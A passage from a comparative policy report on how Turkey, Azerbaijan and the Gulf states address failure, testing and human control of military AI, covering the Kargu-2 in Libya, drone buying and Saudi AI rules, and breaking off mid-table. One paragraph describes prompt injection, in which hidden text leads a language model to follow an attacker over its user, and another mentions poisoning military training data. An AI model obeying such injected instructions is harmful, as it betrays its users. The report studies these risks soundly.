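The most direct official text is the paper Türkiye wrote in English for the 2025 UN survey. It raises bias, misuse and design flaws as concerns, and warns that erroneous decisions could lead to "mistargeting, civilian casualties, or failed operations". It also warns that cyberattacks on the data AI collects could disable critical military systems. Its closing list of challenges includes "anti-AI systems and tactical deceits", a phrase broad enough to cover jamming and decoys.

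The paper covers technical failure and hostile interference but is less clear about other risks. It lists "technological over-dependency" without explaining whether this means officers who accept whatever the software recommends, an army that cannot fight when the software is down, or reliance on foreign suppliers. Turkey wants human control, judgment and oversight to "remain central" to decisions, but the paper does not describe how people might lose control of a machine or discuss anything equivalent to misalignment.

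Turkey also suggests "registration systems" that would let investigators trace how a decision was made. Russia rejects the term "traceability" in the same debate. In the Israeli case, for example, a registration system might show how many seconds an officer spent on each name. The value of such a record depends on who may read it, which Turkey does not specify.

The civilian plans make promises about testing. The president's Digital Transformation Office produced the first national AI strategy, *Ulusal Yapay Zekâ Stratejisi 2021-2025* (Cumhurbaşkanlığı Dijital Dönüşüm Ofisi, 2021). It included a stamp for trustworthy AI, according to TMMOB (2026), the union of Turkish engineers' and architects' chambers. When a parliamentary commission proposed the stamp again, TMMOB asked what had happened to the first one. TMMOB has an interest in pointing out gaps because it wants the legal power to audit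 AI, but its question is fair.

The Ministry of Industry and Technology's current plan, *Türkiye Yapay Zekâ Eylem Planı* (2026), runs until 2030. It promises *bağımsız güvenlik değerlendirmesi*, an independent *güvenlik* evaluation. Because *güvenlik* means both safety and security, this could be a check for dangerous malfunctions or for weaknesses that an intruder could exploit. The opening chapters treat defence as an industrial strength whose engineering experience can help Turkey build humanoid robots and self-driving vehicles. In a foreword, the industry minister warns of risks new to humanity. His examples are biased algorithms, privacy breaches, cyberattacks, disinformation, intellectual property disputes and job market upheaval.

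The president's annual programme for 2026 also provides for risk assessment and certification of AI tools in public administration, according to *Türkiye’s 2026 AI Strategy and the Logic of Middle Power Autonomy*, a commentary from SETA, a think tank close to the government. SETA discusses the programme's military projects separately, including autonomous platforms, coordinated drones and "cognitive" electronic warfare, and does not mention certification there.

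The Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), which runs arms procurement, is also mostly responsible for testing weapons. Its strategy for 2023–2027 calls for testing infrastructure, according to *Turkey’s emerging and disruptive technologies capacity and NATO* (Kasapoğlu and Özkaraşahin, 2024), a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Engineers need a test range to measure reliability, but someone also has to decide which results are acceptable.

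In 2026, SSB published a request for information on ALFA, an exercise for AI, quantum technology and autonomous systems. The scenarios include drone swarms, urban operations and the protection of underwater infrastructure, according to Daily Sabah's *In AI, Türkiye wants to replicate gains achieved in defense industry*. The urban scenario could be a demanding test because civilians far outnumber targets in a city, but only if the organisers count false alarms as well as hits.

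SSB also runs SAYZEK, a programme that brings together AI talent, data and computing for the defence industry. A list of thesis topics circulated by Haliç Üniversitesi (2024), apparently for SAYZEK, includes explainable AI that logs the reasons for its outputs. Turkey later proposed something similar at the UN, although the thesis topic is only a student project and not a requirement for every weapon.

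Turkey's defence ministry has its own branch for AI applications, according to *Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, an *Insight Turkey* journal article comparing Turkey with the United Arab Emirates. The article does not describe any rules from that branch on testing or human control.

### More AI to help people keep up with AI

The fullest academic account of Turkish military AI is *Enabling Technology of Future Warfare*, the political scientist Çağlar Kurç's chapter on Turkey in *The Very Long Game*. Kurç (2024) reports that Turkey has prioritized autonomy in drones since 2011 and later extended this to all uncrewed vehicles. Humans will remain critical to decisions "in the foreseeable future", but the speed at which Turkey develops and fields autonomous systems makes it harder for people and machines to work together. According to Kurç, Turkey's answer is to add AI to decision-support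 systems so that people can decide faster.

Suppose one officer supervises a swarm of ten drones, and each drone sends one request for a decision every minute. The officer then has six seconds for each request. Software could answer routine requests about routes and batteries and pass on only those about targets. If it passes on one request in ten, the officer has a minute for each. But if every request is about a target, software can save time only by suggesting the answer, and an officer who approves the suggestion within six seconds has little chance to check it. Faster decision support can therefore reduce automation bias or increase it, depending on which part of the work it takes over.

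Kurç first published this analysis in 2023 as a separate study, *Enabling technology of future warfare*. *Balancing aspiration and reality* (Kurç, Güvenç and colleagues, 2025) is more concerned with supply and examines self-sufficiency in Turkish defence industrial policy. Supply is also a prominent concern in most Turkish writing on military AI.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, a small loitering munition, has caused more debate about autonomy than any other Turkish weapon. It flies over an area until it finds or receives a target, then dives and explodes. Its maker, STM, is state-owned, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021).

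In March 2020, forces of the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord fought those of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya who was besieging Tripoli. A year later, a UN panel of experts reported that Haftar's convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The panel said these systems could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The passage appears in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

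The panel's wording is less definite than the many news reports that treated this as the first known attack by a robot acting alone. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary piloted drone hit the convoys. "Remotely engaged" suggests that someone was directing the attack from a distance. The weapon may have had a data link that day even if it did not require one. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) pointed out that the panel also did not say for certain that such a weapon killed anyone.

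The panel had little reason to be more precise. It was monitoring sanctions on Libya, including an arms embargo, and a Kargu-2 in Libya was evidence of a breach regardless of how it selected its targets. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the passage is a brief part of a 548-page document, and the UN declined to comment on it.

STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Yet people can operate the Kargu-2 "both autonomously and manually", as KPBS (2021), an American public broadcaster, reported. These statements can both be true, because "autonomous" may refer to several different functions:

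| What the drone does by itself | Who chooses the target | Data link needed during the dive |
|---|---|---|
| Flies to a point on the map | The operator | Yes |
| Follows a vehicle that the operator has marked, then dives | The operator | No |
| Searches an area, picks a vehicle and dives | The software | No |

A drone in the second row "fires and forgets". Only the third row fits this report's definition of an autonomous weapon system. The panel described the capability as "fire, forget and find", and the word "find" points to the third row. But a soldier under attack could not tell the two kinds of drone apart, since both appear and dive without any signal from an operator.

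Wreckage would not necessarily show whether a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously, either. The missing radio in Russia's V2U pointed to autonomy, but a Kargu-2 needs a radio even if its last attack was autonomous, because people can also fly it manually. The mission settings, a flight log or testimony from the crew would be better evidence. STM and the forces that launched the drone are the most likely to have these, and both have reasons to keep them private.

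STM's denial is weak evidence for similar reasons. Autonomy attracts buyers, but after the UN report it also drew calls for a ban. Five years later, SETA's *Türkiye’s AI Strategy and the Coming Technological Order* lists the Kargu among Turkey's achievements and says it uses machine learning for "target classification and engagement". SETA may have meant that the drone tracks a target a person has already chosen. The paper does not mention STM's denial. STM ThinkTech, the company's research arm, has written favourably in Turkish about AI that lets uncrewed vehicles work without direct human control, though not about the Kargu in Libya.

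If a Kargu-2 did choose its own target in Libya, nobody has reported that it malfunctioned, and it may have hit exactly the kind of vehicle its users wanted. The worry is whether such a system can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets, but soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight are not. A classifier that is very good at recognising lorries would treat a lorry full of wounded men like any other, unless its makers had trained it to notice the difference.

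### Failure abroad, dependence at home

Turkish writers do discuss AI going wrong, though often in other countries' systems. In *War Without Borders*, a discussion paper for the research centre of the state broadcaster TRT, Yüksel (2025) objects that algorithms now determine "who lives and who dies", with Israel's Habsora as one example. In the same passage, Yüksel praises the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drone for giving Ukraine an advantage at low cost. The comparison is a little unfair, since the TB2 is an aircraft and Habsora is a targeting tool. Yüksel's objection is moral and would still apply if Habsora never made a mistake.

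The Turkish texts discuss technical weaknesses mainly in relation to the great powers. *Reshaping National Security and the Future of Warfare*, a review article in *Insight Turkey*, covers three English-language books on AI and strategy. It warns of opaque algorithms, system failures, manipulation by adversaries and weaker human oversight. It also mentions "emergent behaviors", or conduct that designers did not plan, which is the closest any of these Turkish texts comes to discussing misalignment. The examples come from the United States, China and Russia, and the most serious risk discussed is untested AI in nuclear command, although Turkey has no nuclear weapons of its own.

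*Insight Turkey* is much more positive about Turkey's own use of AI. Turkish drones have carried out strikes "with high accuracy, minimizing collateral damage", according to *Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, but the article gives no error rate. Much of its evidence consists of statements by Turkish ministers and intelligence chiefs, although it also reports that leaders of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), against which Turkey used the drones, acknowledged the damage. That acknowledgement is good evidence that drones restricted the PKK's movements, but it doesn't show how often drone crews mistook civilians for fighters.

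Turkey made such a mistake in December 2011, when its jets killed 34 villagers near Roboski, on the Iraqi border, after officers watching drone footage mistook a group of smugglers for militants. AI was not involved, but a classifier trained on labels from officers who make this error would learn to make it too. The article's account of Turkish AI does not discuss mistaken strikes.

In Turkey's domestic debate, the danger is usually dependence on foreign technology. TMMOB quotes the parliamentary commission's warning of "systemic" dependence on other countries and a loss of digital sovereignty, because a few companies dominate AI chips and software. TRT World Research Centre's *Türkiye and the Future of AI Sovereignty* describes the result of investing in visible applications while neglecting what they depend on as "strategic fragility". In June 2026, SETA warned that states without their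 own AI would leave vital decisions to "architectures they did not build and cannot govern". SETA was referring to losing control to the country that made the AI, rather than losing control of the AI itself.

This fear has a historical basis in the arms embargo that the United States imposed in 1975 after Turkey invaded Cyprus. Turkey's defence industry originally aimed to end dependence on American arms, according to Brookings' *Can Turkey’s defense industry deliver strategic autonomy for Ankara*. A supplier that withholds spare parts or software updates can ground an aircraft more surely than most design flaws. But, as with Russia's "trusted AI", local production does not make a system accurate.

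Some Turkish sources are exceptions to this pattern. Turkey's intelligence academy warns in a report, covered by Daily Sabah, that oversight and security are falling behind the spread of AI in public institutions, companies and critical infrastructure. The risks in the report include prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. The model may then follow those instructions instead of its user's. The result can look like misalignment, although an attacker caused it. MİT, the national intelligence organisation, lists malicious use among AI's drawbacks in a Turkish-language leaflet, along with cost, lost jobs and social inequality. TMMOB demands that a human always make the final decision, although it was writing about public services.

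The pattern is real, but the sources of these texts may explain part of it. SETA publishes *Insight Turkey*, TRT is a state broadcaster, and STM sells the Kargu. None of them has much reason to list the faults of Turkish weapons. Several of the texts are in English and partly serve to present Turkey to foreigners. Officers are more likely to discuss failure in Turkish, in the journals of the National Defence University or in *Savunma Bilimleri Dergisi* (Journal of Defence Sciences). The texts discussed here include no articles from those journals, so the fact that they almost never mention misalignment is not evidence of what Turkish officers think.

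### How much of the Karabakh war was AI

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountainous region of Azerbaijan that ethnic Armenian forces had controlled since the 1990s. Azerbaijan launched an offensive on 27 September 2020 and recaptured much of the territory within 44 days. Videos of drones destroying tanks, guns and air-defence vehicles made the war famous among military analysts, and it often comes up as an example in discussions of AI in warfare.

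The best-known drone was the TB2, made by the Turkish company Baykar. It can take off, land and hold a course automatically, but a crew at a ground station finds the target on camera and points a laser at it. A small guided bomb then follows the reflected light, so this kind of attack does not require software that can recognise a tank.

Azerbaijan also used Israeli loitering munitions, including the Harop, the SkyStriker and the Orbiter 1K. The Harop can stay in the air for hours before it dives into a target. An operator can watch its video, choose what to hit and call off the attack. According to some descriptions, it can also home in on radar signals, as Israel's older Harpy does.

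A munition that searches for a radar signal and attacks the source without human approval is an autonomous weapon system, even if it only compares signals against a fixed list and uses no machine learning. An aircraft could use machine learning to highlight vehicles on a screen while its crew still makes every decision to attack. People who call Karabakh an "AI war" often conflate autonomy with machine learning. The published videos show what a weapon hit, but seldom whether a person or a program chose the target.

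Most of the famous strikes probably depended on people to find and choose the targets. The drones also had an easier task than they would have against a stronger opponent, because many of Armenia's air defences were old Soviet systems that had trouble detecting small, slow aircraft. Azerbaijan flew old An-2 biplanes without pilots to lure these defences into revealing their positions. *Artificial Intelligence in National Security* observes that drones in general are most effective against opponents with weak air defences. Azerbaijan's success is therefore good evidence that cheap aircraft with good cameras are effective, but only weak evidence that AI is reliable.

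The war gave Turkey another reason to worry about suppliers. The TB2 used a Canadian camera, and Canada suspended exports of it in October 2020 because of its apparent use in Karabakh, then cancelled the permits in April 2021. Turkey had a domestic replacement, but changing cameras can make AI less reliable. A new sensor may produce images with different contrast and sharpness, and a classifier trained on images from the old one may make more mistakes until its makers test and retrain it. The Turkish texts on sovereignty do not connect dependence on suppliers to this reliability problem.

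### Azerbaijan's thin record

Azerbaijan has more experience with drone warfare than most countries in this report, but very little of its official thinking about AI failure is visible. Searches turned up no reply from Azerbaijan to the UN survey, and *The Very Long Game* has no chapter on the country.

The government's short description at the UN of its AI strategy for 2025–2028 does not show whether the strategy covers military use, failure or human control. A civilian strategy might omit all three even if the defence ministry had detailed rules of its own.

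These sources are too few to support a conclusion about Azerbaijani officers, and they would rarely mention those officers however much the officers worried about AI. Azerbaijani military journals would provide better evidence. A search of them should combine *süni intellekt* (artificial intelligence) and *hərbi* (military) with words for error and control, since an author may describe a drone hitting the wrong vehicle without using a technical term.

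Azerbaijan has reason to care about mistaken identity. On 9 November 2020, the day before the ceasefire took effect, its forces mistakenly shot down a Russian military helicopter over Armenia, killing two of the crew, and Azerbaijan apologised. In December 2024, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner near Grozny, and it crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. There is no public evidence that AI caused either incident, but both involved the kind of split-second judgment about an aircraft that armed forces increasingly want software to support.

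### What a buyer can find out

Countries often acquire military AI as part of equipment they buy from a partner, which Borchert and colleagues call "learning by procuring". A buyer may order a drone for its range and camera and receive an image classifier with it.

The maker knows far more about that classifier than the buyer does. It can see which pictures went into the training data, how many tests the classifier failed and in what weather, and what changed in the latest version. The buyer sees a brochure, a demonstration and perhaps a summary of test results, which may come from a range where an unrealistically large share of the objects are targets.

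In 2017, Israeli media reported that employees of Aeronautics, the maker of the Orbiter 1K, had attacked an Armenian position while demonstrating the drone in Azerbaijan. Aeronautics denied it, and Israel suspended the company's licence to export the drone to Azerbaijan. The buyer would have learned little about reliability even from a successful attack, because a drone with almost any failure rate can hit a target once.

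A buyer can run its own trials, but loitering munitions are expensive to test because each one destroys itself. Suppose a munition fails with probability *q*. The chance that *n* of them work in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If a buyer tests *n* munitions without a single failure, it can find the highest failure rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time by solving (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05. At an invented price of $100,000 each, the trials would cost:

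| Munitions tested without a failure | Failure rate the buyer still cannot rule out | Cost of the trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1 million |
| 20 | 14% | $2 million |
| 59 | 5% | $5.9 million |
| 299 | 1% | $29.9 million |

A small country that orders 100 munitions does not have enough to run 299 tests. If it tests 20 and all of them hit, the true failure rate could still be one in seven. These figures also apply only if the test conditions are like those of the war. Twenty hits on a dry plain are weak evidence that the munition will work in mountain fog or against jamming.

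War provides more data, and Turkish companies use their drones' combat record as a selling point. SETA describes Baykar's systems as "validated across multiple theaters under genuine combat conditions". That record is better evidence than a brochure, because thousands of flight hours over Karabakh, Libya and Syria can show whether engines last, whether cameras work in the cold and how well data links withstand jamming. An air force that flew the drones itself, as Azerbaijan did, has its own maintenance records and does not have to rely on the maker's claims.

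Combat provides less information about mistaken targets. If a ministry carries out 100 attacks, 70 of which hit a military target, and publishes videos of 50 of those 70, the public sees only successful attacks. The ministry knows about the other 30 attacks but may not know what they hit, because a crew can watch a vehicle explode and never learn who was inside. The maker may know even less if the customer keeps its failures secret. Neither side then has the whole record, because the maker has the test data and the customer has the combat results.

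Experience with piloted drones also does not carry over to new software. A TB2 crew that chose targets correctly in 2020 proved its own skill and the quality of its camera picture. If a later update adds a program that suggests targets, the buyer has to assess that program from scratch, and the drone's combat record may make the buyer too confident in software that has never been used in war.

A buyer can test image-recognition software more cheaply than munitions. Azerbaijan, for example, could keep several thousand of its own video clips of mountains, villages and roads that the maker had never seen, including many without any military target. Its officers would record what each clip contained, confirm this from other sources, and run the classifier on the clips. Without using any munitions, Azerbaijan could measure how often the classifier raises false alarms with the mix of targets and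 civilians it expects to encounter. The buyer would need access to the software, staff who can design the test, and the maker's consent, which a company may refuse to give in order to protect its trade secrets.

The best time for a buyer to make demands is therefore while negotiating the contract. It could demand the full results of the maker's trials, including failures, and the right to test each update before installing it. It could also insist that the product not change during a war without its approval. A large customer is more likely to get such terms. Close political relations between Turkey and Azerbaijan might help Azerbaijan get them, or might make its officers reluctant to question a Turkish product.

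Turkey's military uses many of the same drones that its companies export, so Turkey has a strong interest in finding faults that cause crashes or missed targets. Its interest in false alarms abroad is weaker, because the customer carries out the mistaken strike and answers for it. The "registration systems" that Turkey proposed at the UN could help customers investigate these mistakes if they came with exported weapons. The customer would need a log it could read without the maker's help, showing what the software recognised and what the operator then approved.

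## The Gulf states: buying, building and little public doctrine

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar import much of their military technology, as Azerbaijan does, but the UAE also owns a large arms maker, EDGE Group. The Emirati texts discussed here are mainly company statements and ministers' speeches, the Saudi ones are mostly civilian rules, and none is a military doctrine. The evidence on Qatar is limited to its arms purchases and the attacks on its territory.

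### EDGE Group and its customer

Abu Dhabi formed EDGE in 2019 from 25 state-owned companies. Warner reported in *Abu Dhabi defence group Edge looks to smart technology* that EDGE's chief executive, Faisal Al Bannai, wanted smarter weapons against militants who use home-made drones and hide among civilians. Identifying such militants is among the hardest jobs for a targeting system, because real targets are rare and look like everyone else.

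In *Exporting unmanned technologies to the world*, an interview with the Emirati military magazine Al Jundi, EDGE's strategy head, Ahmed Al Khoori, said the company had gone from one autonomous product to forty in four years. At about the same time, The National (2024) reported at least 70 products "related to the autonomous sector". The counts probably differ because they use different definitions, since a product "related to" autonomy could be a radio or a control station.

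The magazine asked Al Khoori how EDGE ensured the "integrity and safety" of its autonomous systems. He answered with cybersecurity products, such as network monitoring and encrypted phones. These help against hostile interference but would not stop a drone from mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. When asked about the benefits or challenges of AI, he named only benefits, including less danger to human life. He mentioned testing once, to say that the REACH-S drone had completed it and won an order for 100 units, and he did not mention human control. But he was promoting exports, so the interview is poor evidence of what EDGE's engineers worry about.

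Human control appears elsewhere in the group's material, but not in connection with its main weapons. Renan Annize is a sales manager at Condor, a Brazilian maker of non-lethal weapons in which EDGE bought a majority stake in 2024. He told Aletihad (2025) that AI-powered equipment should keep a way for humans to regain control, especially in law enforcement, where errors can kill. Zawya's *EDGE, TII, Micropolis and SteerAI to deploy advanced autonomous logistics platform*, a company announcement, includes a promise to keep "humans in the loop", though a supply vehicle is much easier to stop than a munition in its final dive.

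EDGE's subsidiary Halcon signed a contract worth AED 1.1 billion (about $300 million) to supply the UAE armed forces with three models of the Hunter loitering munition, according to Zawya's *EDGE awarded contract worth AED1.1bln to supply HUNTER loitering munitions*. The company calls one of them, the Hunter 2-S, autonomous, and says AI lets it fly coordinated missions in a swarm. As with the Kargu-2, a drone that coordinates its own flight may still need a person to choose its target.

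Another subsidiary, Milrem Robotics, agreed to supply the defence ministry with 20 robotic combat vehicles and 40 other unmanned ground vehicles. The National quotes EDGE as saying that Milrem would lead "an experimentation and trial programme" to integrate them into the armed forces. A trial before full adoption is good practice, but the supplier is leading the evaluation of its own product. Integration is also a loose goal, because a vehicle could meet it by driving and communicating well even if it were bad at distinguishing combatants from civilians.

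### Emirati government statements

EDGE is state-owned, but its marketing is not government policy. The UAE defence ministry has announced its own AI projects to support planning and data analysis. Gulf News reported that they are aimed at efficiency and readiness.

Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told a defence conference that integrating AI into defence was challenging and urgent. Warner reports in *UAE minister lays out pressing need and challenges of integrating AI* that he argued machines now produce so much of a country's wealth that defending them is "as critical as" defending sovereignty or lives. This argument concerns attacks on the machines rather than errors they might make. In February 2026 he lectured on national AI policy at the UAE's National Defence College (2026), so senior officers do hear about the subject, but from a civilian minister whose brief is mainly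 civilian.

The UAE government also has a general AI charter, *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its objectives include ethical and responsible use, privacy and data security, but it is unclear whether the charter binds the armed forces.

### Saudi rules without a military exemption

Saudi Arabia has more detailed civilian rules. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) issued its Arabic-language *AI Ethics Principles* in September 2023 and a national risk management framework in April 2026. A law firm describes the framework in Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*. Together they touch on all five kinds of trouble:

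| Kind of trouble | Ethics principles, 2023 | Risk framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | Tests against unfamiliar inputs and unexpected events | Poor reliability; gaps between tests and real use |
| Hostile interference | Protection of data and models from intruders | Security weaknesses and deliberate misuse |
| Automation bias | A check that the design prevents over-reliance | "Over-reliance on the system, too much trust" |
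| Misalignment | Systems should work as their designers intended | A system "doing things it was not meant to" |
| Loss of control | A plan for stopping a system that does not work as required | "Loss of human control" |

The entries for misalignment would also describe an ordinary malfunction. The vocabulary is otherwise clearer than in the Russian and Turkish texts, because Arabic has separate common words for security (*amn*) and safety (*salama*). SDAIA groups *amn* with privacy and *salama* with reliability (*mawthuqiyya*).

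SDAIA applies the principles to all public, private and non-profit bodies that develop or adopt AI, and neither exempts nor mentions the armed forces. A 2022 version allowed a limited waiver, which SDAIA later dropped, according to LegalcommunityMENA's *Saudi Arabia’s AI Ethics Principles 2.0*. The risk framework also covers all government bodies, so on paper both the principles and the framework apply to the defence ministry.

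SDAIA probably did not have military use in mind when it drafted its AI principles. One principle is that AI should not harm people, which would rule out its use in missiles. SDAIA also prohibits systems that pose an "unacceptable" risk to people's safety, and its examples are social scoring, exploitation of children and manipulation of behaviour. The principles have little force in any case. Registration with SDAIA is optional, and Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law Saudi Arabia*, written by lawyers, describes the principles as not legally binding.

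Two of the provisions would be demanding if the armed forces followed them. One requires human oversight of AI whose decisions are irreversible or concern the preservation of life. Under the other, an organisation buying AI from an outside developer should first secure access to all the documentation. An air force that insisted on this would get training and test records, which arms makers rarely hand over.

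The 2026 framework would need changes before it suited weapons. Users rate likelihood and impact from one to four and multiply the two, so a catastrophe with a less than 1% chance per year scores 1 × 4 = 4, a "medium" risk. That may be reasonable for one system. But if an armed force operated 100 such systems, each with an independent 0.9% chance of a catastrophic error per year, each would still be rated "medium" even though the chance of at least one such error in a year would be about 60% (1 − 0.991^100).

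The General Authority for Military Industries regulates the kingdom's arms industry. Its *Business Intelligence and Analytics Policy*, an Arabic document from September 2025, asks companies to check that their data dashboards are accurate and useful. The policy is advisory and does not mention AI. It is one of ten data policies, and none is about AI, going by the subjects listed in the newspaper Okaz. The ten policies cover companies' records, so they were unlikely to include rules on weapons.

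### Rasanah's paper on AI warfare

The longest Gulf text on military AI failure considered here is *Warfare in the Age of AI* (Ahmad, 2025). It appeared in English in the October 2025 issue of the peer-reviewed journal of Rasanah, the International Institute for Iranian Studies, a think tank in Riyadh. Naveed Ahmad, a security policy fellow there, asks how far armed forces will take people out of decisions. The views are his own, and nothing in the article presents them as Saudi policy. The article reviews China, the United States, Russia, France, Iran and North Korea, but no Gulf state. Its 39 endnotes cite English-language works from outside the region.

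Ahmad argues for keeping people involved partly because a pilot or battery commander with doubts may hold fire, while an autonomous weapon "confident" in its data would not. Ahmad also argues that people cannot follow the machine's reasoning and that its trainers will have missed many situations. The paper cites a US Marine AI security system that failed to detect lightly camouflaged people. It adds that companies demonstrate their products in calm conditions against a predictable, inferior enemy.

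Ahmad discusses hostile interference more than is usual in the Gulf texts. Ahmad warns that opponents could poison training data through public sources such as Wikipedia and Facebook, and therefore wants armed forces to build their own databanks. Separate databanks would close off that route, but an enemy could still corrupt the data by repainting the vehicles that a military drone photographs.

Ahmad also argues that unreliable knowledge of AI could lead to war, because neither side can measure the other's military AI and each may believe itself superior and attack first to exploit the advantage. But a government that cannot judge its enemy's AI might equally hold back for fear of a surprise, and Ahmad does not explain why overconfidence is more likely than caution.

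Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is one of the paper's keywords but gets only a sentence in the conclusion. Ahmad expects it in "perhaps half a decade" and sees the interval as time for leaders to negotiate. The paper does not explain how AGI might endanger an army that used it, and it does not mention misalignment. Ahmad worries about governments choosing to give up control, which the paper calls "submission to AI".

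Several details are wrong or doubtful. Ahmad lists Habsora and Gospel as separate Israeli systems, although Gospel is the English translation of Habsora, and states that nobody has yet fielded a weapon that operates without human oversight, which conflicts with Bondar's evidence on Russia's V2U. Ahmad also reports that Israeli and American air defences misfired during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, but cites two newspaper articles dated 2023. One of them, about a Patriot missile and "friendly fire", probably dates from the Iraq war of 2003. The paper is good evidence that these worries circulate in Riyadh, but its account of how air defences performed is unreliable.

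### Other institutes

TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, held a three-day symposium in May 2025 with the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body that the Dutch government set up. According to TRENDS's own account, *Call for Ethical Governance of AI in Defense During TRENDS Symposium* (2025), participants discussed full autonomy, accountability and the difficulty of interpreting AI systems. They also discussed job losses and healthcare.

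The session on Gulf perspectives had five speakers: two AI specialists, a TRENDS researcher, a consultant from PwC and EDGE's Al Khoori. The account names only one serving officer at any session, a Spanish brigadier general. Gulf officials may have been in the audience, but a company executive and a consultant represented the region's practice.

In *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, a policy note for the same commission, Soliman (2025) argues that Saudi Arabia and the UAE can shape norms for military AI. The evidence is almost entirely civilian, including a planned $40 billion Saudi investment fund and Microsoft's stake in the Emirati company G42. Money and data centres give a country influence over who builds AI, but they don't show its position on when a commander should trust it. Soliman recommends that the Gulf Cooperation Council, a regional organisation of six Arab monarchies,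 write joint AI security protocols.

A fuller debate may exist in Arabic, in the journals of Gulf staff colleges or in papers from the Emirates Policy Center, another Abu Dhabi institute.

### Air defence under attack

Gulf air defences have been used more than most. In June 2025, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar that American forces use. That September, Israel bombed a building in Doha, and Qatar's prime minister said that radar had not detected the weapons. His public account of the failure concerned sensors rather than AI.

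The largest test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran and Iran struck at its Gulf neighbours. The UAE defence ministry said that night that it had detected 137 ballistic missiles and intercepted all but five, which fell into the sea, and that it had intercepted 195 of 209 drones (Binnie, 2026, *Gulf militaries claim air-defence success*). By 31 March, the ministry said it had engaged 1,977 drones (Barton, 2026, *Attacks up against UAE as European countries weigh input*). At the first day's rate, about 130 of those would have got through.

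Emirati coverage presented these numbers as a success, and The National (2026) praised an interception rate above 90%. *The Gulf's Baptism by Fire* (2026), from the specialist site Norsk Luftvern, called the performance technically impressive but noted deaths, fires and damage to civilian infrastructure across six countries.

An interception rate also leaves out shots at the wrong targets, so a battery that shot down every missile and every friendly aircraft would score 100%. On 1 March Kuwait shot down three American F-15E fighters, whose six crew members all survived. The US military called it apparent friendly fire and said Kuwait had acknowledged it, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*.

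This incident did lead to a public argument about AI. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked it to the dispute in Washington over weapons that kill without human input. Norsk Luftvern's *Blue-on-Blue Air Defence Coordination Challenges* (2026) blamed a familiar combination of faulty electronic identification of friendly aircraft, autonomous engagement while crews were overloaded, and poor coordination between allies.

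Other accounts of the shootdown do not involve AI. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* attributes it to allies who fought with unconnected pictures of the airspace. *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (Binnie, 2026) reports that Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their intrusion had confused a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, who then shot down the F-15s. The Iranian pilots had an obvious reason to take credit, but if a fighter pilot did fire, automation in a ground battery was not the cause. The public evidence does not settle which account is right, so the incident is weak evidence about AI.

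It is still a useful warning about settings. Suppose, with invented figures, that software tracks 200 hostile drones and 50 friendly aircraft, and marks 95% of the drones and 2% of the friendly aircraft as hostile. It marks 190 drones and one friendly aircraft, so over 99% of what it marks is hostile. A week later, airliners have returned, and the software tracks two drones and 1,000 friendly aircraft. It now marks about two drones and 20 friendly aircraft as hostile. Crews who learned to trust it in the first week would be most prone to automation bias in the second.

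The arguments about AI in Kuwait came from magazines and specialist sites. The Gulf ministries published figures on incoming weapons, but not on how often their systems misidentified friendly or civilian aircraft.

### Secrecy, suppliers or too few writers

Secrecy is a good explanation for why Gulf states haven't published error rates, since Iran could use them to plan its next attack. It doesn't explain the lack of published AI principles as well, because India released five without telling an enemy anything useful. Gulf ministries also shared some information during the war. The UAE released interception figures within a day, including the number of drones it had missed. This looks more like selective disclosure than general secrecy.

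Reliance on foreign suppliers explains much of the lack of public doctrine on air defence. The UAE's systems include the American Patriot and THAAD and the South Korean M-SAM II, according to *Ballistic missile attacks on UAE remain steady* (Binnie, 2026), and their makers know more about the software than the crews do. Qatar depends on American protection and was an early foreign customer for Turkey's TB2 drone. But a government that imports weapons can still write rules for its own officers, as India, also a very large arms importer, has done. Reliance on foreign suppliers also doesn't explain the lack of doctrine for EDGE's products, because the UAE government owns the company and can ask for its test results.

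The third explanation is that few people are in a position to write. The UAE has roughly a million citizens and Qatar fewer than half a million, so each has a small officer corps and few potential authors and editors. Limits on public criticism of the state reduce the number further. This explanation fits the Abu Dhabi panel, where an arms executive and a consultant filled seats that might have gone to officers in another country. It fits less well for Saudi Arabia, which has about 19 million citizens, and for Israel, which has a large military literature despite being a small country.

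Secrecy explains the missing test data, foreign supply explains why little is published about imported air defences, and a shortage of writers explains the lack of debate among officers in the two smaller states. None of these explains why the UAE, which makes its own loitering munitions and announces their sale, could not publish a page on who may launch one and who can call it back.

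## Pakistan, Indonesia, Iran, South Korea and Singapore: five contrasting approaches

Singapore has had public principles for military AI since 2021, and South Korean weapons engineers have published articles on software reliability since at least 2018. Both countries build and buy a lot of military AI. Pakistan, Indonesia and Iran have published less about their own systems, but all five governments answered the UN's 2025 survey, in English. Iran's answer fills about a page and does not describe any way in which AI could fail. The other four submissions do name failures, though not the same ones:

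| Kind of trouble | Pakistan | Indonesia | South Korea | Singapore |
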